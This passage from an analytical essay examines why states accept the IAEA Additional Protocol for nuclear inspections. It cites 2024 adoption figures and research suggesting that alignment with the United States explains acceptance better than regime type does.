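The Additional Protocol provides the best large-scale evidence on acceptance, because nearly every country has had to decide whether to give the IAEA wider access. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 188 states without nuclear weapons had both a basic safeguards agreement and a protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Another 47 had only the basic agreement, and four had neither. These totals include countries such as Japan and Canada that accepted the protocol uneventfully, which a table of famous disputes leaves out, so democracies are more willing to admit inspectors than the eleven cases suggest.

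The main statistical explanation for why some countries go beyond the basic treaty is alignment, not regime type. Political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons assembled data on countries' non-proliferation commitments and found that they were significantly related to affiliation with the American-led order, the Belfer Center reports. American officials lobbied for the protocol country by country. They succeeded with Japan and Indonesia and failed with Egypt, according to *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, the Arms Control Association's review of the book that grew out of this research.

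Joining an agreement may also restrain a state less than it seems to. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* points out that a state may have joined the NPT because it had no plans for a bomb, in which case membership did not restrain it. The same doubt applies to the protocol, which demands little of a country with no nuclear industry. Yet other governments treat such commitments as informative. Kaplow (2015) found that the set of non-proliferation agreements a state had joined affected how likely others were to take burdensome action if it sought nuclear weapons. So a government can change how others judge its later conduct without changing its regime.

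Alignment and democracy are hard to separate because many democracies are American allies. The countries that have one without the other are the most informative, and they show no consistent pattern. Among autocracies with close ties to Washington, Jordan and Kuwait had a protocol in force at the end of 2024, while Egypt and Saudi Arabia did not. Among democracies that often keep their distance from Washington, South Africa and Indonesia had one and Brazil did not. Cuba, a one-party state under American embargo, had accepted one 20 years earlier.
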